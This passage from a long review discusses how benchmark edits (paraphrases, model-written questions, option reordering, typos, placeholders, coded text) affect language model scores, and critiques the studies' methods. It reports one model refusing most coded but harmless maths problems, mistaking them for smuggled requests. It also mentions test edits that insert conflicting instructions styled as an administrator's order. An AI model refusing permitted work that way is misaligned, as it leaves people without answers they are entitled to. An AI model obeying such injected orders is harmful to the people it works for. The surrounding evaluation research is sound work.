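0.954⁹ ≈ 0.65

which is slightly below GPT-4's actual result. Real failures tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the rule probably explains less than the whole drop. But a model can lose almost 30 points without doing worse on any single variant than on the original.

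Errors by the Reference agent add to the loss. It writes the answers for four kinds of variant, and human checkers accepted 95.2% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind. If the errors are independent, all four answers are right for only about 87% of problems, so even a perfect solver would fail about 13%. The drop also appeared on a new collection of school exams that, according to Liu and colleagues, the models had not trained on. GPT-4 fell from 80.7% to 36.4% on these exams, so contamination is unlikely to be the main cause.

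### The probing experiment

Chen and colleagues looked for bias in the writing itself by reducing the method to a single step, in which a model rephrases a question without changing its meaning or gold answer. Mistral Large, Yi1.5-34B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B each rewrote each question with probability p, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

All four models then rated each question from 1 to 10 for confidence that the gold answer was still right. A rating below 5 counts as "no", a rating above 6 as "yes", and a rating of 5 or 6 as uncertain.

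For question j, let sⱼ be the rating by the model that did the rewriting and oⱼ the average rating by the other three. With m questions, the three measures are:

consensus-error rate = (1/m) · Σⱼ (10 − sⱼ)(10 − oⱼ) · 1[all four models answer "no"]

over-confidence rate = (1/m) · Σⱼ sⱼ(10 − oⱼ) · 1[the writer answers "yes", the other three "no"]

under-confidence rate = (1/m) · Σⱼ (10 − sⱼ)oⱼ · 1[the writer answers "no", the other three "yes"]

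The consensus-error rate is high when all the models confidently reject the gold answer. The over-confidence rate is high when the writer confidently accepts the gold answer and the other models confidently reject it. The under-confidence rate is high in the reverse case.

Suppose Llama rewrites a question and rates the gold answer 9, while the other three models rate it 2, 3 and 4. The question adds 9 × (10 − 3) = 63 to the sum for over-confidence. If the last rating were 5 instead of 4, the question would add nothing, because the other three must be unanimous. These "rates" are therefore not percentages, and a few questions near the threshold can change them noticeably.

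### Data bias

Chen and colleagues use "data bias" to mean that a model rewrites questions better in some subjects than in others. They calculated the consensus-error rate for each of the 57 MMLU subjects and compared it with the model's accuracy in that subject.

| Model | Correlation with rewritten questions | Correlation with BOAT edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.45 | 0.15 |
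| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.41 | 0.10 |
| Yi1.5-34B | −0.38 | 0.16 |

The negative correlations mean that the models rejected more gold answers, or rejected them more firmly, in subjects where the writer was weak. All four would be unlikely to arise by chance. Chen and colleagues infer that models write worse questions on subjects they know less about.

Faulty gold answers and shared ignorance could produce the same pattern even if no questions were rewritten. In a subject with many wrong gold answers, such as Virology, good models will lose points and agree in rejecting the gold answer, so accuracy will be low and the consensus-error rate high. Chen and colleagues don't report the same correlation for the original questions, which would be the obvious control.

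The near-zero correlations for BOAT count somewhat in their favour, since BOAT keeps the same answer key and should inherit its faults. But BOAT also changes what the models must rate. Accepting "luster" as an answer is a different task from accepting N or F T F F, and confusion about the format could hide a pattern that comes from the key.

Two of the published p-values for BOAT also look wrong. With 57 subjects, Llama's correlation of 0.15 should have a p-value of about 0.26, but the table gives 0.05. The table also gives 0.12 for Qwen, which should be about 0.46. The corrected values would fit the claim of no correlation better.

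### Model bias

"Model bias" is the advantage a model may get from writing questions that match its own strengths. As the share of rewritten questions rose from none to all, the over-confidence rate increased significantly, most of all for Llama and Yi, while the under-confidence rate hardly changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewriting the questions gives the model that does it an unfair advantage.

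The rise is good evidence that rewriting causes disagreement between the writer and the other models, because the same models rated the same questions at p = 0. It is weaker evidence of an unfair advantage, because the writer may have phrased the question in a way that only it interprets well, or it may have changed the meaning by accident, as the weaker writers did for Zhu and colleagues. If the meaning changed, the other models would be right to reject the gold answer, and the writer would be wrong and have no special skill at the question.

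Alternatively, the writer may be a lenient judge of its own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that research on this since 2024 has found a small and uneven preference that depends largely on style. In one experiment it covers, putting both answers into the same style reduced the preference by a third to a half. The over-confidence rate can't distinguish this leniency from an advantage in answering, because the same model writes the question and rates it.

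The flat under-confidence rate doesn't help to choose between these three explanations, because none of them predicts that it would rise. It would rise only if a model often rewrote a question and then judged that its own version had invalidated the answer, while the other models disagreed.

Both rates stayed fairly stable for BOAT, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of lower model bias. The design nearly guarantees this stability, because a program rather than a model makes the edits, and the "writer" in the formula is one of four raters. No model can gain an advantage from having written the edits, but the edits may still be harder for some models than for others, for instance if one developer has trained its model on more true/false questions than another.

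### Models as the jury

The three measures treat agreement among models as a proxy for the truth. Chen and colleagues justify this by comparing the models to human groups, whose collective judgement people often trust more than an individual's. A group's judgement is reliable to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that grade work against a list of criteria. These models agreed with one another more than with the human graders, and one kind of judge repeated nearly all of another kind's confident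 errors.

Khudov (2026), in *OenoBench*, used three models to judge whether someone could answer a set of wine questions without the source text. The models rated about 83% of the questions as answerable, but the human reviewer solved only about 12%. The models had probably learned enough about wine in training to treat obscure facts as obvious. Their ratings may be accurate for similar models, but they are a poor guide to how hard the questions are for people.

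In the probing experiment, three models that share a misconception can outvote a writer that is right, and the formula then counts the writer's correct judgement as over-confidence. If people checked the questions on which the writer and the others disagreed, they would find out how often this happened and how often the writer had changed the meaning.

### Whether models do better on tests they wrote

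The probing experiment measures ratings, so it can't show whether a model gets more questions right on a test it wrote. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Silencer*. Seven models each wrote a test, and all seven took every test. To adjust for difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the group's average, then compared this relative score with the model's relative score on a test written by people.

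On average, a model's relative score was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test and 0.058 higher on its own test of language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then separated three possible sources of this advantage. To isolate wording, they had the model paraphrase human questions and kept the human answers. To isolate topics, they used questions the model had invented, but had another model, o3-mini, paraphrase and answer them in place of human annotators. To isolate wrong answers, they kept the human questions and used the model's answers as the key.

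| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong gold answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whole advantage, measured separately | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The wording row is closest to what Chen and colleagues call model bias, and the advantages it shows are small. If the group averages 70%, an advantage of 0.021 equals about 1.4 points and one of 0.006 about 0.4 points. Either could reorder nearly tied models, but both are far smaller than the drops of 12 to 21 points that BOAT caused on MMLU.

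Wrong gold answers matter much more. A model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key will often make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer counts as correct. This is a reason to worry more about *CogMath*, where a model supplies some of the answers, than about plain paraphrasing, which keeps the original gold answer.

Model-written tests can also correct an existing bias. Some models had lower relative scores on the model-written tests than on the human-written ones, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination that had inflated those models' scores on the human-written tests. In terms of Proposition 3.1, the covariance is negative because the new questions lowered the scores of the most overrated models.

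The advantage also depends on how well the models know the language they write in. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for translation, translated them and graded the results. For texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked itself first on average. When an independent program graded the translations instead, a smaller advantage remained, so some of the advantage came from the texts rather than the grading.

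Models had almost no advantage on English texts they had written themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that models write varied English but repeat a few patterns in languages they know poorly, and that each model handles its own patterns best. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases at length. Most benchmarks that testers edit are in English, where this problem should be mild. Xu and colleagues use agreement among models as their reference, and acknowledge that it is only a proxy for true quality.

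### Small averages and large exceptions

Newer studies mostly find little advantage on average but large differences between individual models. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), models wrote questions for one another and graded the answers. On average, they scored only 0.039 points higher on their own questions, but one Gemini model scored 0.41 points higher and one Grok model 0.47 points lower. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that require outside tools, reports an average advantage of 0.5 percentage points on tasks written by a model of the same family. Individual models ranged from a 28.2-point advantage for GPT-5.4-mini to a 19.0-point disadvantage for MiniMax-M3.

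Gaps like these don't necessarily come from bias, because some models write harder questions than others. Khudov had five models turn verified facts about wine into questions. Claude models did 9 to 10 points better on questions written by Claude than on the rest, OpenAI's models did equally well on their own questions and the rest, and Google's did 6 to 10 points worse on their own. Google's questions were harder for every model, so the negative gap doesn't show a bias against Google's own models. Claude's questions were easier only for Claude models, as we would expect if those models had a real advantage on them.

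Comparing two models on both sets of questions removes the difference in difficulty:

own-text advantage of A = (A on A's questions − A on B's) − (B on A's questions − B on B's)

Suppose model A scores 70% on its own questions and 78% on model B's, while B scores 68% on A's and 76% on its own. Both models score 8 points lower on A's questions, so A's questions are harder and the advantage is zero. If B had scored 60% on A's questions, the advantage would be 8 points. The formula doesn't show which model benefits from its own writing, because an advantage for B on B's questions would raise the result just as much as one for A on A's. Separating the two effects requires questions from a third writer.

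An advantage of this kind can matter even when it affects only one or two models. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge conversations written by another model. GPT-5.5 came second when it wrote the conversations itself and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. The same change moved Opus from eleventh to third. The order of the other models stayed almost the same, so a tester could trust most of the ranking but not the writer's own place in it.

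Testers still often rely on a single model to rewrite questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase almost all of about 54,000 questions. Repeating the rewriting with other models is one way to check such results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) did this for a scoring method that uses paraphrased answer options to narrow the gaps between languages. The gaps shrank whether Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases.

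Yuan and colleagues instead combine questions written by several models. A randomly chosen model paraphrases each question, the models compare their answers before one of them decides the answer key, and the final test draws more questions from writers whose results agree with the combined results. Together, these steps raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The weights given to the writers also tracked how much each one favoured itself, with a correlation of 0.86, so agreement among models can be a useful signal despite their shared errors. But Xu and colleagues warn that a model used to remove another's style may add its own.

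A simpler precaution is to leave out each model's own questions when scoring it. *DynamicMCPBench* includes a ranking calculated this way. GLM-5.1 succeeded on 50.3% of all tasks, which put it in second place, but on 71.9% of the tasks written by models in its own family. It succeeded on 46.4% of the tasks written by other families, level with the model in third place.

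## Edits that should leave the answer unchanged

If an edit doesn't change the correct answer, a model that answers differently before and after the edit must be wrong at least once. Invariance tests rely on this, so testers need the answer key only to tell whether the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

An edit can change individual answers while barely changing the overall score. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which the model could answer a question or reply that the answer was unknown. Using a single fixed order of the options misstated the overall rate of "unknown" replies by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and replying "unknown" when the order changed.

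If an edit accidentally changes the correct answer, a model that answers the edited question correctly will look unreliable. Testers therefore have to check the edits before they judge the model.

### Checking the edits

When an edit follows a fixed rule, a program can check it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) reversed, rearranged or encoded the text of competition problems, and for each edit they wrote a second program to restore the original. If the restored text matches the original, the edit has lost no information. They had to clean the problems first because mathematical notation uses backslashes. Reversing a line can put a backslash in front of a letter "b", and a computer may read that pair as an instruction to delete the previous character. Being able to restore the original doesn't show that the edited text is as easy to read.

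No program can reverse a paraphrase. In a study published in August 2026, Golsefid had a language model write most kinds of edits and ran several automatic checks on each one. One check confirms that the numbers needed for the answer are still there. In another, a model classifies whether the new text implies the original, contradicts it or does neither. An edit that adds text can imply the original and still change the answer. "Mark has 12 trees, plants 13 more and then cuts down 5" implies everything in the original problem, but the answer is 20 instead of 25. A model judge must therefore also confirm that added sentences are irrelevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. No person checked a sample, which Golsefid lists as a limitation.

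Strict checking can remove much of a published test. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 600 rewritten MMLU questions with AI assistance, 100 from each of six published kinds of rewrite. The audit accepted all 200 questions of two kinds and 61 of the 100 with misleading extra information. It rejected all 300 questions of the other three kinds, which rearrange the grammar, for instance into "It was Mark who planted the trees". The audit's records show that some decisions were defaults with exceptions, so it may not have examined every question individually.

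On questions it had originally answered correctly, Qwen3-32B failed 8.6% of the accepted rewrites and 7.4% of the rejected ones, so the rejected rewrites did not raise its failure rate. Either the audit was too strict, or the changes in meaning rarely affected which option was correct.

Human checkers are slower than a model, but their judgments do not depend on how another model interprets the questions. As with contrast sets, human checkers are most useful when they answer the edited questions themselves.

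### Option order and labels

Early studies found that reordering the answer options had large effects. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2024 that it produced performance gaps of about 13% to 85%, which they attributed to models favouring certain positions when uncertain between their top choices. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to the option letters, since a model may tend to choose "A" whichever answer it labels. Alzahrani and colleagues showed that reordering could change models' leaderboard rankings.

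Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often answers change from where the changed answers go. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that with four options each one appears once under A, B, C and D. A question flips if the model chooses a different option, by content, in at least one rotation. A question that does not flip contributes one answer to each letter, so only flipping questions can make the overall distribution uneven. For each letter,

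f = (1 − F) · (1/K) + F · g

where f is the letter's share of all answers, K is the number of options, F is the flip rate and g is the letter's share of the answers to flipping questions. Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f − 1/K = F · (g − 1/K)

so the unevenness of all the answers is the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the flipping questions.

Suppose two models both answer A 31% of the time and every other letter 23% of the time. When the options are reordered, the first model changes its answer on 20% of the questions, and 55% of its answers to those questions are A. The second changes its answer on 60% of the questions, and 35% of its answers to those are A. A tester who only counted letters would think the two models were equally affected, even though option order influences three times as many of the second model's answers.

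The researchers applied this to 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct answer. For 15.4% of the pairs of models on a given benchmark, the order of the options determined which model scored higher. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this is arithmetic. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer over its K rotations, so with an average accuracy of A,

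F ≤ K · (1 − A)

and a model that scores 95% on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the relationship also held where this limit had no effect.

One common remedy, correcting for a model's bias towards certain answer letters, reduced the 16.7-point variation to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another, asking each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then combining the probabilities, reduced the variation to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. Some of the added consistency came from repeated errors, since the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8.

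Rotation changes an option's letter and its position together, so it can't show whether a model prefers certain letters or certain positions. Separating the two requires changing the labels while keeping the options in place, as label replacement does in BOAT.

Option order can also affect a model's answers in ways that a bias toward one letter doesn't explain. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, most of which the model assigned almost no probability. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only these unlikely options, while the others kept their letters and positions, still changed 15.3%. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 11.0% and 6.0%.

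The order of the answer options can also change the effect of rewording a question. Hu and colleagues tested rewritten logic questions under four option orders and found 32 rewrites that made Qwen3-32B switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. A tester who tried a single order would have missed most of them or attributed the errors to the wording alone.

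Most of these results come from models that choose a letter immediately. Models that reason first seem less affected. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the choices on the US law school admission test for eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no meaningful effect on accuracy. However, the strongest models made too few errors to show much of an effect. GPT-5 answered 98.8% of 1,037 questions correctly, and if it stayed that accurate in every order, at most 6% of its answers could depend on the order of the five choices. Two small models scored only 57% and 63%, so more of their answers could have depended on order, but Ku compared accuracy before and after shuffling, which can miss answers that become wrong if others become right. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test for models that read images, also found that accuracy changed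 by only 0.33% and the ranking stayed the same.

A model can pass a shuffling test without seeing the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models only the answer options from 400 legal questions and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The models' average success rate across positions stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their success rate in the printed order. They were recognising the correct option from its content, which shuffling does not change.

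### Raising the severity step by step

Most invariance tests apply an edit at one strength. Golsefid instead tested seven kinds of edit at up to five strengths each, to find out where a model begins to fail. The edits were made to the 100 GSM8K problems used to build the GSM-Symbolic templates. Six kinds of edit keep the answer, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out what is wrong.

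For most of the edits, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

change = 1 − 2M/T

Here M is the number of characters that match between the original and the edited text, and T is the combined length of the two. A candidate written for level 3 counts as level 2 if it turns out milder than intended. The level of a conflicting instruction depends on how forceful it is, from a mild "perhaps" to text written to look like an administrator's order.

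The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the unedited problems:

collapse point = the smallest k for which acc(k) < 0.80 · acc(0)

OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the unedited problems, so it counts as collapsed when its score falls below 78.4%. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini solved 72.3%, so its threshold is 57.8%. The table gives the number of tests for each edit and the level at which each model collapsed.

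| Edit | Tests | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 573 | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and other noise | 751 | none | none | none | 2 |
| Layout and formatting | 818 | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | 605 | none | none | 1 | none |
| Longer, padded text | 737 | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 600 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
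| Unanswerable problem | 389 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A relative threshold makes models of different ability comparable, but "none" can still mean a loss of almost a fifth. Golsefid therefore also calculates accuracy with more weight on heavily changed problems. By this measure, o4-mini lost almost nothing, scoring between 96.5% and 99.0% on the first five edits in the table. GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3% on the unedited problems to 68.3% with irrelevant sentences and 64.8% with padding. Phi-4-mini lost no accuracy with padding but fell from 72.3% to 47.2% with noise. A single robustness score would not have shown these differences in the models' weaknesses.

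Edits that add conflicting instructions may not belong in the answer-preserving group. The arithmetic stays the same, but a model may treat text that appears to come from an administrator as changing the task. A wrong answer then reflects how the model chooses which instructions to follow more than whether it understood the problem.

The results for unanswerable problems varied greatly with what made them unanswerable. The models correctly refused or pointed out the flaw in 92% to 95% of cases when information was missing and in 78% to 90% when the text cited fabricated evidence. They did worse on values that nobody could know yet (36% to 74%) and on invented entities (33% to 67%). On impossible premises, such as Mark cutting down 20 of his 12 trees, the three larger models objected in only 7% to 8% of cases and usually did the calculation in the rest. Phi-4-mini objected in 47%, so being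 better at arithmetic did not help.

The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompt did not stop the models from refusing when information was missing. The scores also depend on GPT-4o mini, which was one of the models tested and also judged the replies to the unanswerable problems.

Averaged over all the edits, accuracy fell sharply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and between 41% and 46% for the others. This drop is weak evidence of how heavy noise or long texts affect accuracy, because the average includes the unanswerable problems. Their five levels mark different reasons a problem can't be answered rather than increasing strengths of the same edit, and the problems at level 5 have impossible premises.

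### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found much larger effects from typing errors. In 10% of the words, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. For comparison, they added fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text without damaging any word. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with fillers.

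They also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Besides GSM8K, the tests were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 100 questions per test.

| Test | Wrong keys, no reasoning | Wrong keys, reasoning | Swapped letters, no reasoning | Swapped letters, reasoning |
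|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse, perhaps because an early misreading spreads through more steps. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. With wrong keys, excluding HellaSwag shrinks the average gap between the two modes from about 5 points to less than 2. On PIQA, reasoning helped. Each test has only 100 questions, so chance can move each figure by several points.

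A simulated typing error can also change the correct answer if it alters a number. If swapping two digits turns Mark's 12 trees into 21, the correct answer becomes 34, but the answer key still lists 25. A model that correctly adds 21 and 13 gets no credit, although it could not have known from the text that the number was once 12. In an analysis of four small models, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that 77% of answers that had been right became wrong when a swap altered a number, compared with 33% when it did not. They interpret this as evidence that accuracy falls most when an error destroys information the model can't recover elsewhere. That is reasonable, but such an edit no longer leaves the answer unchanged, so the resulting loss of accuracy doesn't show a lack of robustness.

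The 33% remains a real weakness in these small models. A further experiment supports this: damaging the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while damaging an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered it by 2.5.

The researchers explain the losses by how models split text into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling breaks it into unusual pieces. Their most direct test is inconclusive. Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.4% of 500 clean problems, 66.2% when harmless words were added to match the number of tokens, and 64.2% with wrong-key typos. But it solved 68.2% with swapped letters, which broke up the words just as much. A larger analysis of 4,160 answers, however, found that more broken words went with more failures. The kind of break also seems to matter. Errors typical of scanned documents split words even more, but lowered the GSM8K score of a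 70-billion-parameter Llama model only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%.

Repairing the text did not reliably restore accuracy. A spelling checker recovered some of the loss in two of four conditions but lowered accuracy further in the others, because it sometimes replaced a misspelled word with the wrong one. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to repair its own BoolQ prompts reduced its accuracy from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions were about.

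### Placeholders instead of names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested whether models rely on familiar words when they answer questions about cause and effect. Their main source is CLadder, a collection of yes/no questions that supply probabilities and ask what follows from them. The edit replaces "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂ but keeps the probabilities the same. A model that works from the probabilities should give the same answer after the edit, while one that relies on having learned that smoking causes cancer may not.

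When placeholders replaced the names in questions about the effect of an intervention, the average accuracy of five models with up to 14 billion parameters fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. The average for nine larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. The smaller models lost the most accuracy on stories about topics on which people hold strong beliefs, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points), but gained 8.8 points on stories about water. This pattern is good evidence that the names influenced the answers.

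Two other results that Yu and Zhou use to rule out general confusion are less convincing. Placeholders did not lower accuracy on questions about plain probabilities, or on a version of CLadder whose names were already nonsense words. But the smaller models scored 50.8% on the plain probability questions, where guessing gives 50%, and were also close to chance on the nonsense version, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

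Some edits also broke the question. One original question gives the probability of a ringing alarm for people who do and do not drink coffee, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. The program replaced "drinking" with "X₂" but left "drink" unchanged, so the edited version asks whether "X₂ coffee" makes the alarm more likely. It never defines X₂, though a careful reader might guess the meaning. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer from yes to no, and its confidence fell from 100% to 55%.

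The largest losses come from two tests of everyday cause and effect. The larger models' scores fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. On these tests the program replaced every noun, which can remove the information that determines the answer. For example, predicting what happens when an object falls on a stone floor requires knowing whether it is a glass or a pillow. These figures are therefore poor evidence of fragile reasoning.

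Caliper also mostly tests models without reasoning, because it asks for a one-word answer or compares the probabilities of the options. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, lost less on all three tests (3.2, 15.7 and 15.1 points), even though about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Problems written in code

Golikov and colleagues made the text much harder to read without changing the problem it contains. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding US competition for school students, and applied 13 transformations:

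| Group | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Substitution (3) | add "not not" before words, replace words with opposites, or wrap them in meaningless symbols |
| Mixing (3) | alternate the lines, words or characters of two problems |
| Reversal (3) | reverse the order of sentences, of words, or of the characters in each word |
| Grids (4) | write the text in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in rows or columns that change direction |

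Reversing the characters of each word turns "Mark has 12 trees" into "kraM sah 21 seert". Unlike in the typing-error study, the model can recover the 12, because the prompt explains the rule and tells the model to restore the text before solving the problem. The prompts explain every edit except "not not".

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average over the 13 transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%. The open-weight models lost up to 54%. All the models did fairly well on the substitutions, which leave most of the text readable. The open-weight models did worst when the letters of a word were no longer next to each other, and some solved no problems. Even Gemini solved only 65% of the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down the columns of a grid, compared with 99% when it ran along the rows in alternating directions.

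Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, nearly as much as the weakest open-weight models, but for another reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training or filters mistook the coded text for an attempt to smuggle in a forbidden request, which is a common use of such codes. They counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so

score = (1 − refusal rate) · accuracy on the problems it answers

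A model that refuses half of the problems and solves 96% of the rest scores 48%, the same as a model that answers every problem and gets 48% right. Both are equally unhelpful to someone who needs an answer, but only the second has trouble with the mathematics. Excluding refusals from the score would also be unfair if Claude refused the hardest codes most often. Reports should therefore give the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered problems separately.

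The models could write at most 32,000 tokens, and running out of space also counted as a failure. Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average on problems whose text was written around a rectangle and solved none of them, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. A higher limit might have raised its score, or the model might have kept writing without solving the problems.

The researchers regard the coded problem as the same task at the same difficulty, because a person with pen, paper and the rule could decode it. They did not test people. Decoding is extra work even when the rule is simple, and one miscopied digit ruins the solution. If a model copies each character correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will restore a 300-character problem perfectly with probability

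0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so it could lose a quarter of its score without getting any worse at mathematics, if every miscopied character mattered. The mathematical problem is the same, but the task now consists of decoding and solving. Asking the models only to restore the text would show how much of the loss belongs to each part.

Golikov and colleagues tested this without the decoding. They put several unrelated problems into one prompt and scored only the answer to the last one. All five open-weight models did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, while the closed models were less affected. Long stretches of a model's own earlier working can therefore harm its later reasoning. This may explain some of the loss on coded problems, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

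### Why the studies disagree about the strongest models

Two of these studies tested GPT-5.4. With its reasoning at the highest setting, it lost only 3% when whole problems were written in code. With reasoning set to high, it lost 14.7 points when a tenth of the words contained a wrong letter. A code that looks impenetrable may be easier to undo than a few typing errors, because it preserves every character and comes with instructions, while a typing error can permanently destroy information.

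The AIME problems may also have been in GPT-5.4's training data, since they were public long before its release. If so, the model could produce a memorised answer after decoding only half of a problem, which would make it look more robust than it is.

Whether edits could change the numbers probably explains much of the disagreement about typing errors in arithmetic. Golsefid discarded any edit that altered a number needed for the answer, and o4-mini then solved 98.9% of the noisy problems by the weighted measure. In the typing-error study, where numbers could change, GPT-5.4 lost up to 23 points on GSM8K. This doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 23-point loss on HellaSwag, where numbers seldom matter. The HellaSwag result is hard to reconcile with *Brittlebench*, in which typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by only about 2%, and the HellaSwag test needs repeating with more than 100 questions.

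The studies also differ in which models they call frontier models. Yu and Zhou use the term for open-weight models that answer without reasoning, some of them from 2024. Golikov and colleagues use it for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. The performance of strong reasoning models mostly dropped little after edits that clearly preserved the answer, such as shuffled options, paraphrases, new layouts and irrelevant sentences.

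Researchers have begun to test newer models on longer tasks, where one small change can affect every later step. *AgentPerturb* (2026) alters what AI agents encounter while they work and covers ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. It runs each task only once and leaves the randomness at each provider's default, so the edit may not be the cause of a different outcome on a single task. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) introduces a single disturbance during a scientific task, keeps the instructions and tools the same, and averages three runs with the disturbance and three without.

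## Edits that should change the answer

A model that has memorised the answer to a question, and gives it however the question is worded, passes every invariance test. To catch it, a tester has to edit the question so that the memorised answer is wrong.

One GSM8K problem describes 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The number of balls is

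total − blocks − animals − rings = 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14

A model that keeps replying 14 looks robust if the tester only rewords the problem, because the answer stays the same. If the tester raises the total to 70, the answer becomes 22 and the model fails. The same formula gives the correct answer for other numbers, but the tester has to exclude any that don't make sense, such as a total of 40, which would leave −8 balls. Ideally, the new question is as hard as the old one.

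### Problems turned into templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then generated 50 versions of each problem, or 5,000 questions in all.

They checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers, and read ten generated versions of each. After testing the models, they reviewed every question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

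Other versions change the length of the problem. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A second extra clause adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which changes the answer to $18.

The last version adds a clause that should not change the answer, so unlike the others, it tests robustness. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

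The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models in percent.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
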